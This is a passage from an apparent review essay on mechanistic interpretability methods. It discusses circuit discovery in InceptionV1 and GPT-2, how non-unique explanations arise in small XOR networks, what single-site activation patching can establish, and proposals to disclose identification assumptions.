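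Their example of good practice is a study of curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues grouped the neurons in the network's first five convolutional layers by what they respond to, then traced the connections and found that simple edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. To check whether the curve detectors were really detecting particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. The curve detectors responded to all of them. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed design, and its responses to the same images were very similar to the original's.

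Rebuilding a circuit tests whether the researcher's account of its organisation is detailed enough to work, which freezing cannot do. A rebuilt circuit that works shows that the design can produce the behaviour. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this design comes from the connections and responses that the researchers traced in the original network.

Another test of an explanation is whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit,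 and that the circuit does not fully explain how the S-inhibition heads behave on these inputs.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call for more studies of this kind, in which researchers map a model's errors and edge cases to narrow down how it might work. They think the field separates the study of behaviour from the study of mechanisms too sharply, since a biologist looking for a mechanism starts from the behaviour and keeps returning to it.

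Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. A neuron's firing is a single step in the explanation of the worm's reversal, but it also has its own mechanism of ion channels. Head 9.9 could likewise be a single part in an account of the whole task, or it could be divided further, for example into the directions in which it reads and writes names. The most useful level depends on whether someone wants to predict errors, control outputs or detect deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best level depends on the user's purpose, but argue that each network contains a unique underlying explanation for researchers to recover.

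## Can the same results fit several mechanisms?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi may be right that each network contains one underlying explanation, but experiments could still fail to single it out. Suppose components A and B each write 1 in the intact network, and a researcher ablates them one at a time. The output falls from 2 to 1 in both cases. Two hypotheses predict this:

$$Y_1 = a + b \qquad\qquad Y_2 = a + b + 2(1-a)(1-b).$$

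Under the second hypothesis, a backup restores the whole output if both components are missing. The extra term is zero whenever $a$ or $b$ is 1, and at least one of them is 1 in every state the experiment reaches. The two hypotheses therefore agree on all the data, and repeating the experiment will not distinguish them. Ablating both components will distinguish them, because $Y_1$ is then 0 and $Y_2$ is 2.

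This is a problem of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that the available interactions with a model cannot tell apart. Evidence can identify the class without showing which hypothesis in it is correct. In the example, the effect of ablating A alone is identifiable, because it is 1 under both hypotheses, but the effect of ablating both components is not. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

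### Counting the rivals in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation and count how many pass the field's usual tests. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies that researchers use. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 subnetworks computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each of these circuits by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

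The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, the researcher replaces those neurons' activations with their activations from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

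A second XOR network shows how some of the competing readings arise. One of its circuits has 24 readings, two of which differ only in the last gate. If $p$ and $q$ are the two neurons that feed the output, the output is "not $p$" in one reading and "$q$ and not $p$" in the other.

| State | $p$ | $q$ | "not $p$" | "$q$ and not $p$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
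| Inputs 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both neurons forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No input produces the state in the last row, so the readings make the same predictions whenever the network runs without intervention. A researcher could distinguish between them by setting both neurons to the activations that count as 0.

Another disagreement among the 24 readings is harder to settle by experiment. One neuron in the first layer has a high activation when neither input is 1, a middling activation when one input is 1, and a low activation when both are. The neuron computes "not both" if the researcher counts middling activations as 1, and "neither" if the researcher counts them as 0. Each reading ignores a difference between two of the three activation levels. The totals therefore include both rival claims about the network and alternative labels for the same activations.

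The 85 circuits may not all be competing explanations either. Each can compute XOR alone, but the network could use several at once. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone.

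Researchers who match algorithms to networks also have to assume something about how a network encodes the algorithm's variables. Most assume that each variable corresponds to a set of directions in activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a restriction on the encoding, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs.

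Sutter and colleagues matched a simple algorithm for indirect object identification to Pythia language models. With a flexible nonlinear translation between activations and variables, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so the translation must have been supplying the algorithm. With a linear translation, the match was close to perfect only after training. A match is therefore evidence that a network implements an algorithm only if the permitted translations are simple enough that an untrained network would fail to match.

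### Different circuits in one language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task, indirect object identification. They trained a search to find a set of connections that performs the task with every other connection set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The first set had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. Both produced the right name every time, although they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either set.

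Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, but their results show only that either set of connections can do the task in isolation. When they deleted the first set and left the rest of the network running, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. The deletion removed the 96 connections that the two sets share but left the second set's other 1,193 in place. Either the second set relies on the shared connections, or it works only when the rest of the network is silent.

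They also found a set of three connections that performs the task. The mechanism Wang and colleagues proposed needs at least four, to link the input, a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head, a name mover and the output. The three connections must therefore use a shorter route, and the experiment does not show that GPT-2 ordinarily relies on it.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small groups of neurons using questions that take two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer, Scar, depends on first identifying the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Yavuz then did the same with all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases,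 two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's confidence in the right answer had been lower (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

The neurons' effects were mostly additive. In a typical case, a scaled sum of their individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation among subsets. If 12 neurons each shift the answer a little and a few of these shifts are enough to change it, many different subsets will change it. Several sets of neurons can then explain the changed answer, even though there is roughly one answer to how much each neuron contributes.

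Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must predict D when A B C appears again. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, some using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits had different connections, even when repeated searches used equally common tokens, and those for rare tokens were larger. But circuits found with one kind of token generally worked on the others, and the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

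Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this difference. The main result still doesn't rule out very small differences, or differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

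Sometimes the circuits really are different. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences with more people in them. Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 had both circuits work on each other's variants, 86 had only one do so, and 7 had neither. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, since a circuit that works in one direction may simply contain the other circuit and some extra parts. Researchers therefore have to run each circuit on the other's inputs to tell whether the two are separate mechanisms, because comparing their connections is not enough.

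### What patching one site at a time can miss

Most patching studies change one component per run. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which hypotheses such a study can never separate. Suppose component A feeds component B, and one number describes each output. The clean values are $a_0$ and $b_0$, and the connection is linear, so B computes $b = ma + c$. The study reaches only two lines of states:

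- patching A lets B recompute, so $b = ma + c$;
- patching B leaves A at its clean value, so $a = a_0$.

Now consider the term

$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c).$$

The function $g$ is zero on both lines, because its second factor is zero on the first line and its first factor is zero on the second. Any hypothesis $f(a,b)$ about the output therefore makes the same predictions for this study as $f + \lambda g$, for any number $\lambda$. For example, let $a_0 = 1$ and $b = a + 1$.

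| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $Y_1 = a + b$ | $Y_2 = a + b + g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A to 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch B to 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A to 3, hold B at 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Patch A to 3 and B to 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Under both hypotheses, raising B from 2 to 5 in the clean network adds 3 to the output. After A changes to 3, the same change in B still adds 3 under the first hypothesis but adds 9 under the second. A researcher who measured B's effect once and reused it after altering A could therefore be badly wrong, and patching one component at a time would not reveal the error.

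Kadu and colleagues also calculate how much single patches fail to detect. A polynomial that is zero all along the line $a = a_0$ must have $a - a_0$ as a factor, and one that is zero along $b = ma + c$ must have $b - ma - c$ as a factor. Every undetectable polynomial is therefore a multiple of the product of these factors, $g$. A cubic in two variables has ten coefficients, and the undetectable cubics are the linear combinations of $g$, $ag$ and $bg$, so single patches miss 3 of the 10 dimensions.

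A cubic in five components has 56 coefficients. Patching one component traces a line, along which a cubic has four coefficients. The five lines meet at the clean state, so together they fix only $1 + 5 \times 3 = 16$ quantities, leaving 40 of the 56 dimensions (71%) undetermined. Patching the components jointly, with four values for each, would determine all 56 coefficients.

Real connections are rarely exactly linear, and their curvature helps distinguish between mechanisms. In the idealised cases that Kadu and colleagues analyse, a connection through normalisation hides only terms of degree five or more, and a connection through a softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) hides no polynomial.

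Trained models showed a milder form of the same problem. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses. But in 171 of those runs, the mean square of the term $g$ was more than ten times larger on jointly patched states than on singly patched ones. An interaction that typically shifted the output by 1 under joint patching would therefore shift it by less than about 0.32 under single patching, so single patches give much weaker evidence about it.

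That finding is about how visible an interaction would be, and it doesn't establish whether the models have one. Kadu and colleagues planned the analysis after inspecting the data, and the runs share prompts and tasks. Summarizing each component with one number may also hide an interaction that the full vectors would show.

Their direct test needs no such simplification. It asks whether a name mover's effect in GPT-2 small stays the same after someone alters an S-inhibition head upstream. If $u$ and $v$ are replacement outputs for the two heads and 0 stands for a clean output, the change in the name mover's effect is

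$$T = \big[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\big].$$

In the example above, $T$ is 0 under the first hypothesis and 6 under the second. Single patches do not give $Y(u,v)$ or $Y(u,0)$, so Kadu and colleagues ran both. In the median run, the root-mean-square change in the name mover's effect across the tested states was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change for a single state in each run had a median of 17.4% of the typical size.

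A model fitted to the single patches could not have predicted this. Its typical error in estimating $T$ was 7.45 logits, while always guessing zero gave a typical error of 0.010 logits.

In a second study on 24 new prompts, the size of the change met both limits that Kadu and colleagues had set in advance. They had also planned to compare these heads with heads that have no known role in the task, but most of those effects were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure, so they still call the result exploratory.

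The test also sets the name mover's output in every run, so it cannot show whether the S-inhibition head changes that output, which is how Wang and colleagues think the circuit works. It does show that the final score combines the two heads' outputs almost additively.

### Should papers state their assumptions?

Economists who claim that one thing causes another normally state the assumptions under which their data would show it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They list three assumptions behind claims based on activation patching:

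- **Circuit completeness:** the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the score reflects the property that the claim is about.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper, even one with a high faithfulness score, should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, give a test, sensitivity analysis or possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

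Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so the figures are not an estimate of how common the problem is.

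In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers. In 57% of cases, they agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.26. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an argument about identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

Lin and Liu put most weight on the finding that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has one. The finding therefore rests on the first ten papers.

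The proposal doesn't depend on the audits, however. Its main difficulty is that different claims need different assumptions. A researcher has to assume that the circuit is complete to claim to have found the whole mechanism, but not to claim that head 9.9 contributes to the answer. Stating an assumption also doesn't test it. Wang and colleagues never listed completeness as an assumption, but they searched for sets of heads that violated it and reported the ones they found, which is more useful than listing it. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become a formality, and want reviewers to check for real tests.

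### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response to these rival explanations is to stop claiming to have found the mechanism. Chen and colleagues describe a circuit as "one valid realisation among many", though still causally relevant. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that researchers must rule out alternatives before calling a set of components the mechanism.

The other response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that if explanations are for predicting and controlling a network, several can be good at once. In the dispute over patching along single directions, Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations still predict and control behaviour. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar position held by Neel Nanda and others, who would judge methods by how well they do on test tasks chosen so that success indicates progress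 towards some ultimate goal.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite changes to a model's stored facts that disappear when someone rewords the question. The same problem applies to the two hypotheses about A and B, since an engineer who will only patch one component can use either hypothesis, but an engineer who plans to alter both components has to know which is right.

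Stating a purpose therefore limits which hypotheses a researcher must separate, though it doesn't remove the need for identification. For example, Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right group of directions for a set of related concepts, while editing its knowledge requires the individual directions. Stating a purpose seems to me the best answer to the dispute, because it lets researchers leave rival hypotheses unresolved when choosing between them would never change what they do.

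Researchers who want a unique explanation need stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. They also raise the possibility that uniqueness is unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

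Philosophers of mind make a related argument from multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental state. As *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) explains, many of them follow Jerry Fodor in concluding that psychology has its own subject matter, which neuroscience cannot replace. If one psychological state can have many physical forms, no single physical description is equivalent to it. By analogy, the claim that GPT-2 finds the repeated name and outputs the other one could be true whichever heads carry out those steps. Several circuits would then be a problem for claims about heads but not for claims about the algorithm.

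Multiple realizability also limits what behaviour can show. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) borrows an example of two clocks that look identical from the outside, but one is digital and the other analogue. Someone who has seen inside only the digital clock would be wrong to infer that the other works the same way.

The argument helps only partly with rival explanations of one network. The clocks are separate objects, each with its own mechanism, whereas the 85 XOR circuits share one set of weights. Which circuits contribute to a given run is a matter of fact, and a full account should include all of them. Méloux and colleagues also found the reverse of multiple realizability, several algorithms that fit the same network, so explaining a network by its algorithm rather than its heads does not avoid the problem.

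Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest comparing two models' algorithms without first identifying either one. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this principle, they make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. If the models share an algorithm, variants of the first model should resemble the second about as often as they resemble the first.

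Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. The method gave high scores to networks with the same algorithm and lower scores to the rest. On indirect object identification, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But Sun and Toneva made the variants of these language models by altering components outside the circuits published in earlier studies. Using another circuit that performs the task equally well would produce different variants and might change the scores.
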